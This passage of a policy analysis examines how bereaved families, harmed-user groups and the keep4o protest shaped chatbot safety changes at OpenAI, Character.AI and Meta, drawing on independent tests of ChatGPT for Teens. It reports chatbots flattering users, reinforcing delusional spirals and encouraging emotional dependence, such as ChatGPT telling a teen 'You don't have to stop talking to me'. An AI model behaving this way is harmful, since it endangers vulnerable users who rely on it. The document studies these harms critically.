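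In its August post, OpenAI said it was working on an update to how ChatGPT handles distress. It gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play, or explore the idea and subtly reinforce it. After the update, it would explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest. The Raines' suit was about suicide, so it wasn't the reason for this plan. OpenAI may have learned of the problem from adults who had come out of delusional spirals and had been describing such responses for months, but it could also have found examples in its own logs.

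OpenAI also said in August that it was convening an advisory council of experts in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. Cases of AI delusions had already begun to emerge, so the company may have been responding to them. But none of the families who later testified to the Senate asked for a council, and a company can easily set one up for the sake of its reputation.

**Age prediction.** In January 2026 OpenAI said it would automatically estimate users' ages from how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and what age they give. Families and Common Sense Media had demanded age assurance, but OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had rolled out age prediction to support its plans for a version of ChatGPT for adults, which it could hardly offer without a way to keep children out. California's companion chatbot law, which imposes duties toward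 known minors, took effect the same month.

**Trusted contacts.** The August post mentioned letting users name someone for ChatGPT to contact in severe cases. OpenAI began releasing this feature to adults on May 7, 2026, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The chosen friend, relative or caregiver may receive a notification if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a problem. It is one of the few changes aimed at adults, and might have helped some of the partners and parents who write to the Human Line Project. But the user has to set it up, and a person who believes ChatGPT has chosen them to save the world may not think they need it.

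### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

On the day Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024, Character.AI introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company must have prepared them earlier, possibly because it expected the suit.

The company took a much bigger step a year later. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's announcement on October 29, 2025, that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by November 25 and be limited to two hours of them a day until then. The company would also add an age-assurance system. Minors made up about 10% of its 20 million users (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so about two million people would lose its main feature.

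The timing suggests that pressure from Congress influenced the decision more than the lawsuits did. Senators had introduced the GUARD Act one day earlier, while Garcia had sued a year earlier. The company said it was responding to news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents, and did not list the lawsuits among its reasons. Yet it said that open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", which is very close to the plaintiffs' argument that the problem is the design, not individual bad messages.

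The best evidence that the families influenced Character.AI is how closely its new policy matched Garcia's request. In September, she asked the Senate for age checks that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. Six weeks later, Character.AI announced nearly the same restriction for its own service. Companies seldom turn away a tenth of their users, and OpenAI has refused to do the same. Character.AI may have decided that the legal risk of serving teenagers outweighed the revenue from them, but much of that risk came from the families' lawsuits.

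People who knew the case disagreed about who deserved credit for Character.AI's age limit. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, told Bloomberg Government in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company take responsibility this way. In the same article, Kathleen Farley of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, argued that the decision was voluntary and compared it to age ratings for movies, but she also expected that government probes and the public outcry over the litigation might lead other companies to follow.

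Andy Burrows runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity set up in memory of a girl who died by suicide. He credited the media and politicians for the ban and thought Character.AI wanted to act before regulators forced it to, according to BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*. His explanation is fairly compatible with the families', since the families supplied the cases that senators and journalists used, and the company acted before Congress could.

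The campaigners weren't satisfied. Garcia called the age-verification plan "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work. ParentsTogether, a parents' group, also found the enforcement unclear. Meetali Jain pointed out that the company had not addressed what suddenly losing a chatbot might do to teenagers who depended on it. Some of those teenagers may also have moved to less careful services. Adults kept the same product, and Jain said the ban did not change the incentives behind its design.

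### The retirement of GPT-4o

Matthew Raine asked the Senate in September 2025 to make OpenAI either guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. In its public explanation two weeks earlier, the company said that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not mention harm.

To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, which carries reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, gives another reason. OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people briefed on the decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly in October that the model was harming some users.

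The 0.1% figure is a weak explanation, because OpenAI had helped make it that low. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. Hundreds of thousands of people may still have been using it.

Etienne Brisson of the Human Line Project called OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 overdue and said most of the project's 300 cases involved the model. Lawyers suing OpenAI credit their lawsuits for the decision, but the company had already tried to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, before the Raines sued. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI quickly brought it back for paying customers. In February 2026, the company also retired several other old models that campaigners had not targeted. AI companies regularly replace their models, and GPT-4o would have been retired eventually.

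The lawsuits do more to explain why OpenAI didn't give in to its users a second time. By February it faced more than a dozen coordinated or pending suits, most of them about GPT-4o, and keeping the model in ChatGPT could have led to more. But OpenAI kept the model in its API, which other developers use to build products on its models. If safety had been the main reason for the removal, OpenAI would probably have removed the model there too.

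### Other changes in 2026, and other companies

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions that ChatGPT turns on when an account belongs, or seems to belong, to someone aged 13 to 17. It includes study tools, parental alerts about eating disorders as well as suicide and self-harm, and rules against romantic language, emotional dependence and claims to have feelings.

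Those rules address bereaved parents' complaints. But by then OpenAI also faced new state chatbot laws and had agreed on a ballot proposal with Common Sense Media. Less than two weeks before the launch, in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), OpenAI had announced a partnership with the association, whose representative had testified beside the families. Because so many organizations were asking for similar things, it's hard to say how much the families influenced the rules.

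Governments seem to have influenced OpenAI's policy changes on violence more than the groups did. In August 2025 the company said that it might report imminent threats to others to the police, but that it was not reporting users at risk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy. It later wrote to a Canadian minister that it had changed its rules for referring violent cases, and that a meeting with ministers had made clear that Canadians expected more.

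In 2025, Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said that the guidelines' examples of such conversations were inaccurate and that it had removed them. Later that year, it announced controls that would let parents block AI characters and see summaries of what their teenagers discussed with AI. The leak explains these controls better than the lawsuits do, because most of the lawsuits were against Character.AI and OpenAI.

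Anthropic and Google offer a rough comparison with OpenAI. Bereaved families had not targeted Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in 2025, and they had sued Google over its ties to Character.AI, not over Gemini. Yet when Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI that November, it noted recent improvements in how leading chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. If chatbots improved whether or not families had sued over them, the lawsuits can't fully explain OpenAI's progress. The other companies may have wanted to avoid being sued next, but better models and ordinary safety work could also explain the improvements.

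### Direct contact and refused demands

When Allan Brooks came out of his spiral in May 2025, he sent OpenAI a formal complaint. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks first got several automatic responses and then a reply from a support worker, signed without a surname. The worker wrote that his case went beyond ordinary errors and revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". Brooks decided to sue. The reply suggests that someone at OpenAI understood the problem three months before the company's public post, but it doesn't show that his complaint reached anyone who could change the product.

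OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries. It later drew on more than 170 mental health professionals for a ChatGPT update, according to eMHIC's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Improve Handling of Sensitive Mental Health Conversations*. Clinicians can judge whether a reply is safe, but someone who has been through a spiral may notice other things, such as when praise became convincing. Character.AI did say it had listened to parents, but it didn't name any.

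The Human Line Project doesn't seem to have counted on persuading companies in private. Brisson told Patriquin that change would probably start in the courts and that governments would eventually require it.

Companies have turned down or ignored several demands:

- **Withdrawing GPT-4o.** About six weeks after Raine's testimony, Altman promised that paying adults could keep the model, at least for now. OpenAI reversed this three months later.
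- **Keeping minors off ChatGPT.** Common Sense Media asked for this in October 2026. OpenAI disputed the findings behind the request.
- **Making study hours compulsory.** OpenAI says it deliberately lets teenagers leave the tutoring mode that their parents have scheduled, after consulting education experts and teenagers.
- **Redesigning companion chatbots for adults.** Character.AI's changes applied to minors only.

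### Do the new safeguards work?

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer substandard responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, and that the update involving 170 professionals reduced such responses by a further 65 to 80%. The company wrote and graded these tests itself, but outside researchers have also found improvement. The MIT Media Lab, which conducted the study of heavy users, reports that the newer model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises. In *DelusionEval*, a later OpenAI model endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o.

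The safeguards for teenagers have done worse. Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" a month after the parental controls arrived, although it found the safeguards had improved. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which Common Sense Media's research arm published in October, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

#### The same questions before and after the launch

The Youth AI Safety Institute was already testing ChatGPT when OpenAI announced the teen version, so it repeated the same prompts afterward. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that replies to 201 of its 390 mental health prompts should include a crisis resource. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

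| Share of the 201 responses that... | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the teen to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| asked the teen a question | nearly all | 13% |

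ChatGPT made 74% of warranted referrals, down from 77%, which means about six more misses out of 201 prompts. News reports emphasized that it missed more than one in four, but it had missed almost as many before. The drop in questions from ChatGPT looks more serious, since a clinician would want to know whether a teenager was safe at that moment.

Results also varied by topic. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT named a hotline 77% of the time, down from 88%, but the share of responses that offered some resource stayed at 88%. Hotline referrals fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression and rose from 4% to 58% on prompts about substance use. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted them.

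The institute's clinical reviewers often liked what ChatGPT wrote. It refused to help a teenager hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother and urged her to see a pediatrician. It generally didn't give instructions for self-harm or take part in sexual role-play. The institute rated it "unacceptable" under a rule that a product must recognize at least 95% of the most serious crises, not by averaging all the test results.

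OpenAI's ban on friend-like behavior made little difference to ChatGPT's responses to 168 prompts about everyday teenage life. When a user wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," both before and after the launch. This may be the most discouraging result for families who believe that attachment to a chatbot isolated their child.

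The two rounds took place weeks apart, so OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model in between. The comparison can therefore show that ChatGPT's answers changed, but not that the teen settings caused the change.

#### The dispute over alerts and age prediction

To test parental alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent, and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. Two accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts in total. Of the two alerts before the launch, one came three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how alarming a conversation is.

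OpenAI said that linking accounts takes time and that most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute replied that testers had linked some accounts for less than the roughly three hours required, but others for longer.

Both explanations predict alerts on old accounts and none on new ones. Accounts that had been linked for more than three hours could show which explanation is right, but the institute gave no figure for them. Either way, parents had reason to be confused, because OpenAI added the three-hour delay to its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft.

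In a test of ChatGPT's age prediction, testers posed as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT acknowledged that one user was 13 but never switched any account to the teen version. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said that age prediction deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some extra protection in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to prove that age prediction fails, but two weeks is a long time for a child in a crisis to go without the teen version.

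OpenAI also said its larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18 during the test period. That doesn't contradict the institute's results, which measured how often ChatGPT gave a hotline in response to a fixed set of prompts. The total could rise because more teenagers were in distress, or because ChatGPT was giving hotlines to people who didn't need them. The objection about linked accounts doesn't affect the referral results, since linking a parent isn't supposed to change ChatGPT's advice to a suicidal teenager.

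Common Sense Media campaigns for limits on minors' use of chatbots, but it also receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it rates. The institute shared its draft with OpenAI and made some corrections, but it did not measure how consistently its raters scored the responses.

Even alerts that work won't reach most families if few parents turn them on. The institute warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls for social media have had this problem. A teenager can also unlink the account at any time.

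The table rates the evidence that the groups influenced each change, whether or not the change worked.

| Change | Date | Demand it matches | Main rival explanation | Case for influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break reminders | By August 2025 | Harmed users' complaints about marathon sessions | OpenAI's study with MIT | Fairly strong, mostly through the press |
| OpenAI's safety post | August 26, 2025 | The Raines' allegation that safeguards failed | OpenAI had already planned a post | Strong for the date, weak for the content |
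| ChatGPT parental controls | September 2025 | Warning parents about flagged messages | Standard remedy; work already underway | Fairly strong for the date |
| Handling of delusions and mania | From August 2025 | Harmed users' accounts of spirals | Internal data; better models | Moderate |
| OpenAI's advisory council | Announced August 2025 | No clear demand | Reputation | Weak |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors | November 2025 | Garcia's call to keep minors off chatbots | Senate bill, FTC inquiry, press | Strong, partly through lawmakers |
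| Meta's parental controls | Announced October 2025 | Parental oversight | Leaked guidelines | Weak |
| ChatGPT age prediction | January 2026 | Age assurance | Planned adult version; state law | Weak to moderate |
| Retirement of GPT-4o | February 2026 | Raine's call to withdraw it | Routine replacement; low use | Moderate |
| OpenAI's police referral rules | By 2026 | Warning of violent users | Canadian government | Weak |
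| Trusted Contact for adults | May 2026 | Relatives' wish to know about a crisis | Expert advice | Weak to moderate |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Limits on humanlike behavior; more alerts | State laws; Common Sense Media; psychologists | Moderate, but hard to isolate |

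## Who speaks for harmed users

At the Senate hearing in September 2025, Amy Klobuchar asked the witnesses whether Congress should block state AI laws. Three of the five were parents who had come to describe what happened to their own children. By asking this, she treated the parents as spokespeople for everyone a chatbot might harm, although no group of such people had chosen them.

People can speak from their own experience without anyone's permission. Matthew Raine can describe his son's last months whether or not other parents agree with him. But speaking for others requires their consent, as when a client hires a lawyer. Lawmakers can also make someone a representative without anyone's consent by inviting that person instead of somebody else.

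Allan Brooks speaks from experience about his own spiral. It is less clear whom he speaks for as an employee of the Human Line Project, which doesn't seem to have a way for its roughly 400 members to vote on what it asks for. Reports from relatives are a harder problem, because the affected person may not agree that they were harmed. A woman who thinks ChatGPT lets her talk to spirits, for example, may not see that as harm. Morrin and colleagues reprint the 13 questions on the project's form for relatives, and none asks whether the affected person agrees to the report. That is understandable, since some of these people have died and others were psychotic.

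### Who is missing

Hearings and bills focus on children, but the median age in the King's College data is 35, and only 13 of the reports (7%) concern minors. Twelve of those came from the young people themselves and one from a relative. In the Senate, by contrast, parents spoke about teenagers, and no teenager testified.

These figures don't show that children are a small share of the people harmed, because bereaved parents had lawyers and journalists to turn to and may never have seen the form. Lawmakers also have good reasons to start with children, because governments already limit what companies can sell them and a rule for minors takes little away from adults.

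People still in a spiral are the hardest to hear from because they don't think of themselves as harmed. Relatives describe them instead. Those who recover may not want to talk about it. Etienne Brisson told The Hustle that his uncle, whose case led him to start the project, is still deeply ashamed.

### What each side wants

Parents such as Megan Garcia want companies to keep minors off companion chatbots altogether. They don't think better filters are enough, because they see a child's attachment to the chatbot as the danger itself. They don't believe a 14-year-old can be expected to resist a character that seems to love him.

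Adults who have come out of a spiral mostly ask for something other than age limits, which would not have helped Brooks. He needed a warning that long conversations can go wrong and a chatbot that detected when his did. Brisson compares chatbots to cigarettes and cars, and accuses the makers of those products of rushing them out without safeguards and blaming the victims.

Other adults say the safeguards themselves hurt them. Many belong to keep4o, a protest movement that wants OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, the model the Human Line Project wanted gone. They describe GPT-4o as a companion, a creative partner or a disability aid, and they resent anyone who calls that an illness.

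Adults harmed by chatbots have a sharper conflict with keep4o than the parents do. One petition, *Let Users Choose*, proposes limiting GPT-4o to adults, with a minimum age of 18 or 21, and making users responsible for their own conversations. Parents who mainly want minors kept off the model could accept that. Brooks could not, because he was an adult when he was harmed, and OpenAI could use a clause about user responsibility against people like him.

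### The keep4o protest

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers in less than 24 hours, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* The movement's own account says it took up to 48 hours.

A second dispute began in September, when users noticed that ChatGPT was switching them to other models in the middle of sensitive conversations. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces this to a safety measure that OpenAI had announced on September 2, a week after the Raines sued. Sending distressed users to a more careful model is roughly what many critics of OpenAI wanted, but keep4o saw it as someone else interrupting a private conversation. Paying users called for "no forced routing" in a petition titled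 *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*.

#### Methods and results

The movement responded to the retirement announcement of January 2026 with the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). It demanded that OpenAI restore GPT-4o, apologize, and publish the model's weights, the numbers other people would need to run it. It also asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate Banking Committee to investigate, threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions on February 13, and accused OpenAI's staff of mocking grieving users. Wu confirms one example, a post in which an employee hoped that GPT-4o "dies soon".

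OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule. In May, #Keep4o Community (2026) sent the company a case file proposing an extra subscription for an unchanged GPT-4o, with a daily limit on use to control costs. The group said OpenAI never replied. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that a supporter published a more modest plan on October 7, in which OpenAI would release the finished model as an archive but keep its training data and methods secret. Some people still reach GPT-4o through other developers' products, but OpenAI will remove it from the API on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

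Keep4o won in August 2025, keeping GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months, but then lost. The win is probably a clearer case of influence than any the harmed users' groups can point to, since it came within days and OpenAI said it had acted on feedback from paying users. If the model was as dangerous as the lawsuits allege, the extra months also prolonged the risk to others.

#### How large is it?

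A petition to keep the model had about 21,900 signatures in February 2026, far more than the Human Line Project has members, though joining the project requires a video call and signing a petition takes only a minute. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten per account, published between August 2025 and March 2026.

The case file gives a total of over a million posts, which the group describes as an estimate. The figure could be right, because Wu left out replies and reposts. The case file also relies on an analysis of 61,846 posts from the same months. These must be the posts Wu later published on, so it would be a mistake to count the two as independent studies.

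Wu used a language model to sort the posts. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its conversational style and 29% users' rights. Of those that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions and 42% wanted access to the model. Only 1% asked for compensation or similar redress, in contrast to the lawsuits. The percentages are rough because Wu has so far checked only how the model sorted reasons, using one human coder and 200 posts.

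The protest was about work as well as companionship. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from the protest's first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks.

Lai also found that 52% of posts describing the change as "forced" or "imposed" talked about rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The press release says this "proves" that the protest was predictable and that losing GPT-4o causes "neurological" bereavement. Lai read social media posts and took no brain measurements. The 52% figure comes from 31 posts, and Lai calls it suggestive.

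#### Did GPT-4o help, and did losing it hurt?

The movement's best-known evidence is a survey led by a doctoral student, which had 604 respondents at the time of the press release and 645 in the later case file. Three quarters said their human relationships had improved while they had stable access to GPT-4o. Among those who used it as a disability aid, 47% said their therapist viewed this positively, and none reported a negative view. Seventy percent of surveyed users blamed the model switching for worse sleep, stress or wellbeing.

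These numbers have the same weakness as the Human Line Project's. People who love GPT-4o had the most reason to answer, and nobody asked the therapists. The press release compares the benefit to that of antidepressants, but researchers test antidepressants by giving some patients a placebo, while this survey asked people to remember how they felt before and after.

The movement has also collected more than 1,300 testimonials, and its case file lists "medication reduced or eliminated" among the benefits. A relative could report the same event to the Human Line Project as a harm, so a doctor might want to know whether those patients reduced or stopped it on medical advice.

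Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models are colder. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models, and had an automated system score all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10:

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
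| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance. The difference in noticing a crisis was too large to be chance, and it was much larger at some moments. When a minor began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for noticing, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o was better at withholding advice that should come from a professional, so its defenders are right that something got worse.

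The test isn't a full answer to them, though. Each conversation had only ten turns and no memory of earlier conversations, and the later models were small. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o every night for a year was probably missing something that a short script can't reproduce. The test does show that a user can find a model warm without noticing that it misses signs of danger.

The best evidence that sudden changes hurt people comes from *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists 30 times a company changed or withdrew a chatbot that people used for companionship. Half involved safety, legal or similar rules, including Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors. For 19 of these 30 events, the paper compares Reddit posts from the 90 days before with posts from the two weeks after.

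After an average change, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, and the odds that it expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2% would afterward. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Changes that cut people off from what sustained the relationship had worse effects. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to save old conversations.

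These results probably overstate the typical effect, because the researchers usually included a change only if users had visibly objected to it. They also measured posts rather than people, and upset users may have posted more. They didn't test whether changes made for safety hurt users more or less than other changes. Even so, a company that withdraws a companion chatbot should expect some users to be distressed and plan for it. Advance notice and a way to save conversations wouldn't have conflicted with anything the parents asked for.

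#### Is keep4o a group of harmed users?

The group is organized, with a press address, a survey, an archive and joint demands, though it has no public membership list or elected leaders. Whether its members are harmed users depends on what they say injured them. Most say it was the loss of GPT-4o, which resulted from a company's decision rather than from using a chatbot. The complaint about model switching is closer to a claim of harm from use, because someone who was in crisis and felt abandoned when ChatGPT began responding differently is reporting, as Brooks is, that the chatbot's behavior hurt them.

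Based on that complaint, keep4o seems to me to qualify as a group of harmed users as much as the Human Line Project does, since both rely on unverified accounts from people who chose to come forward.

Some critics would go further and count the attachment itself as the harm. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher's warning that a model this good at responding to emotion can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The movement calls such arguments gaslighting, and says the label "AI psychosis" lets the industry dismiss a breach of trust as mental illness. The movement has a point, because grieving the loss of something doesn't prove it was harmful. But people in a delusional spiral also insist that they are fine, so a user's own word can't settle whether the attachment was harmful.

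### Privacy and free speech

Keeping minors off a chatbot usually means checking adults' ages too. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a doctor, and a check that uses official identification can attach their legal names to those conversations. The documents can also leak. In October 2025 Discord, where the Human Line Project meets, said that hackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users. Its contractor had been using the photos to settle disputes about age.

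Estimating age from behavior avoids the documents but requires the company to study how everyone uses the product. It also makes mistakes. If a service has 900,000 adult users and its software wrongly classifies 5% of them as minors, 45,000 adults would have to prove their age or accept a restricted version.

Supporters of age checks reply that chatbot companies already hold their users' conversations and often their payment details. A phone or app store could also confirm that someone is over 18 without sharing their name. That would address much of the objection about privacy, but not the one about speech. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision on age checks concerned pornography, which states could already keep from minors. Teenagers can legally discuss most of what they talk about with chatbots, so a ban would probably need a stronger justification.

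Monitoring conversations for signs of a crisis could also harm some users. An alert to a parent could help a boy like Adam Raine, but it could endanger a girl whose distress comes from a violent father if he receives it. People who know that someone may be watching might also stop confiding. In the keep4o survey, 86% of respondents said they felt monitored or censored, and the press release says disabled users often avoided ChatGPT during crises for this reason. If that happens widely, crisis detection will miss some of the people it is meant to help.

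Software that improves the chatbot's reply affects the user's privacy little, so the case for it is strong even when the software is often wrong. Telling a parent, a friend or the police requires much better evidence of danger. This distinction doesn't satisfy keep4o, which objects to switching mostly as a loss of control, since its members chose one model and got another.

### People who say chatbots help them

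There is good evidence that some chatbots help people. Keeman and Keeman cite a trial in which Woebot, a chatbot built to deliver therapy, reduced symptoms of depression in young adults. Woebot has since shut down. The evidence is mixed for chatbots not designed as treatment. Do and colleagues summarize studies in which AI companions made some people less lonely, and a longer experiment in which heavier users became lonelier and more dependent.

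Users can often see both the appeal and the risks of chatbots. One person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) missed GPT-4o's warmth but also named emotional dependence as the biggest concern: "I am not blind. I see that I am." Two other interviewees called AI companions "yes men" and said they had to ask for criticism.

The harmed users' side replies that a product can help most people and still need a safer design, as with medicines. A testimonial also reflects only one moment. Brooks used ChatGPT for recipes and for advice during his divorce before he asked about pi, and during his spiral he would probably have written a glowing review. This is a reason to follow users over time instead of collecting stories from either side, though it doesn't mean keep4o's members are deluded.

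Restrictions also have drawbacks. A lonely teenager who loses a companion chatbot may make a friend, switch to a worse chatbot or find no replacement. Lawmakers who hear only from bereaved parents cannot weigh these outcomes.

### Who the campaign depends on

Few harmed users or families could run a national campaign alone. Their allies bring money, expertise and contacts, and also have their own aims.

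| Ally | What is documented | What is only suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Injury lawyers | They choose which cases to bring, and such lawyers usually take a share of any award | That fees push the campaign toward deaths and large settlements |
| Common Sense Media | It takes money from OpenAI and other companies it rates, and backed a joint ballot proposal with OpenAI | That the money softened its demands |
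| AI policy groups | Americans for Responsible Innovation uses harm to children to argue for a federal duty of care | That such groups mainly want broader limits on AI |
| Technology companies | Google publicly supported several state chatbot bills, and McQue reports that companies sought exemptions for key products | That companies back child-safety campaigns to get weaker laws |
| Researchers | OpenAI and Google helped fund the study of 19 users' chat logs | That the funding affected the results |

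The suspicion about lawyers is reasonable but hard to test, because law firms' agreements with their clients aren't public. Families might put the worst cases first even without lawyers' influence, because those cases move people.

The evidence on whether company money has influenced Common Sense Media is mixed. The group worked with OpenAI on a ballot proposal, which could mean that it had become less critical of the company or that it wanted to get a policy passed. Its harsh rating of ChatGPT for Teens afterward suggests that OpenAI had not bought its silence. A full account of what each company gives the group, and for what, would help more than guessing at motives.

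AI policy groups and bereaved parents can want the same law for different reasons. That becomes a problem only if a group presents its own priorities as those of the families, or abandons them once it has what it wants. Cynthia Montoya testified against a child-safety bill in Colorado, which shows that at least some parents will oppose a bill that others promote in their name.

The clearest effect of these alliances is that harmed children get more organized support than harmed adults, which doesn't require bad faith from anyone. Child-safety organizations exist to protect children, so they pay for polls, product tests and lobbying about children. Adults who report harm have no established organization of that kind. They have the lawyers, who need cases, and the Human Line Project, which runs largely on its founders' savings. Keep4o has even less, with no documented major outside funder.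 Its members are therefore free to say what they like, but they haven't yet had the hearing in Congress that the parents got.

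## Comparison with patient movements

Like adults harmed by chatbots, earlier groups with few allies organized around an illness whose cause was disputed. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists changed how the US government tested drugs. Families in Woburn, Massachusetts, tried to find out why so many local children had leukemia. In 2020, people who stayed ill after COVID-19 named their own condition online. The table compares these movements with the chatbot campaign.

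| Measure | AIDS activists | Woburn families | Long COVID patients | Chatbot campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How members find each other | Existing gay organizations | As neighbors | Social media and an online support group | Reddit, press coverage and lawyers |
| Whether medicine recognizes the condition | Yes, with an antibody test from 1985 | Leukemia yes, but not its cause | Not at first | "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis |
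| Who produces the evidence | Medical researchers, later with activists' advice | State officials, and Harvard statisticians working with residents | Patients, then researchers too | Researchers, using members' reports and chat logs |
| Main opponent | Drug regulators and research officials | Two companies | Skeptical doctors and officials | Chatbot companies |
| Who pays | Community fundraising | The families' lawyers, and the state for its own studies | Patients, through unpaid work | Founders' savings, law firms and child-safety groups |
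| First policy change | Permission to import unapproved drugs, 16 months after ACT UP's founding | Hard to identify; the state was investigating by 1980 | British clinical guideline, 8 months after patients began organizing | California's companion chatbot law, 12 months after Megan Garcia sued |

The last row depends on the starting date. Doctors reported the first AIDS cases in June 1981, seven years before the import rule, but ACT UP, the protest group that pushed for faster access to drugs, was still new when the rule was introduced. The chatbot campaign has moved about as quickly as the others. Legislators had already spent years arguing about children and social media, which probably helped.

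### Three ideas from sociology

In an embodied health movement, people argue from what an illness has done to their own bodies. Zavestoski, Morello-Frosch and colleagues (2004) give two other features in *Embodied Health Movements and Challenges to the Dominant Epidemiological Paradigm*: members typically challenge existing medical knowledge or practice, and they often work with scientists while doing so. The Human Line Project fits this description quite well. Its members say that chatbots can harm people who were well, which some psychiatrists doubt, and they give researchers their chat logs. Bereaved parents fit it less well, since they describe what happened to their children, not to themselves.

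The sociologist Phil Brown, a co-author of that chapter, had earlier coined the term "popular epidemiology", according to Discover's *The Lifesaving Work of the Man Behind "A Civil Action"*. It refers to residents investigating illness in their own community. Brown's *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* defines it as a process in which laypeople gather data and enlist experts to understand a disease, treat and prevent it, and remove the contaminants responsible. Residents and professionals often disagree about how good the data must be and how much statistical certainty to require.

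Etienne Brisson's questionnaires were a first step toward popular epidemiology. Epidemiologists compare the number of people who fell ill with the number who were at risk, but his project can count only people who report harm.

People have lay expertise when they lack scientific credentials but have learned enough to take part in scientific arguments. In *Impure Science*, Epstein (1996) treats credibility as something people have to win, by gathering support for their claims and by seeming like someone who can speak the truth on a subject. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, Joubert summarizes four ways AIDS activists won credibility. They learned the language of medicine, presented themselves as the voice of everyone with the disease, tied their moral demands to arguments about good research, and took sides in debates that scientists were already having.

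The Human Line Project has done less of this. So far it has mainly given researchers material and contacts.

### AIDS activists and drug trials

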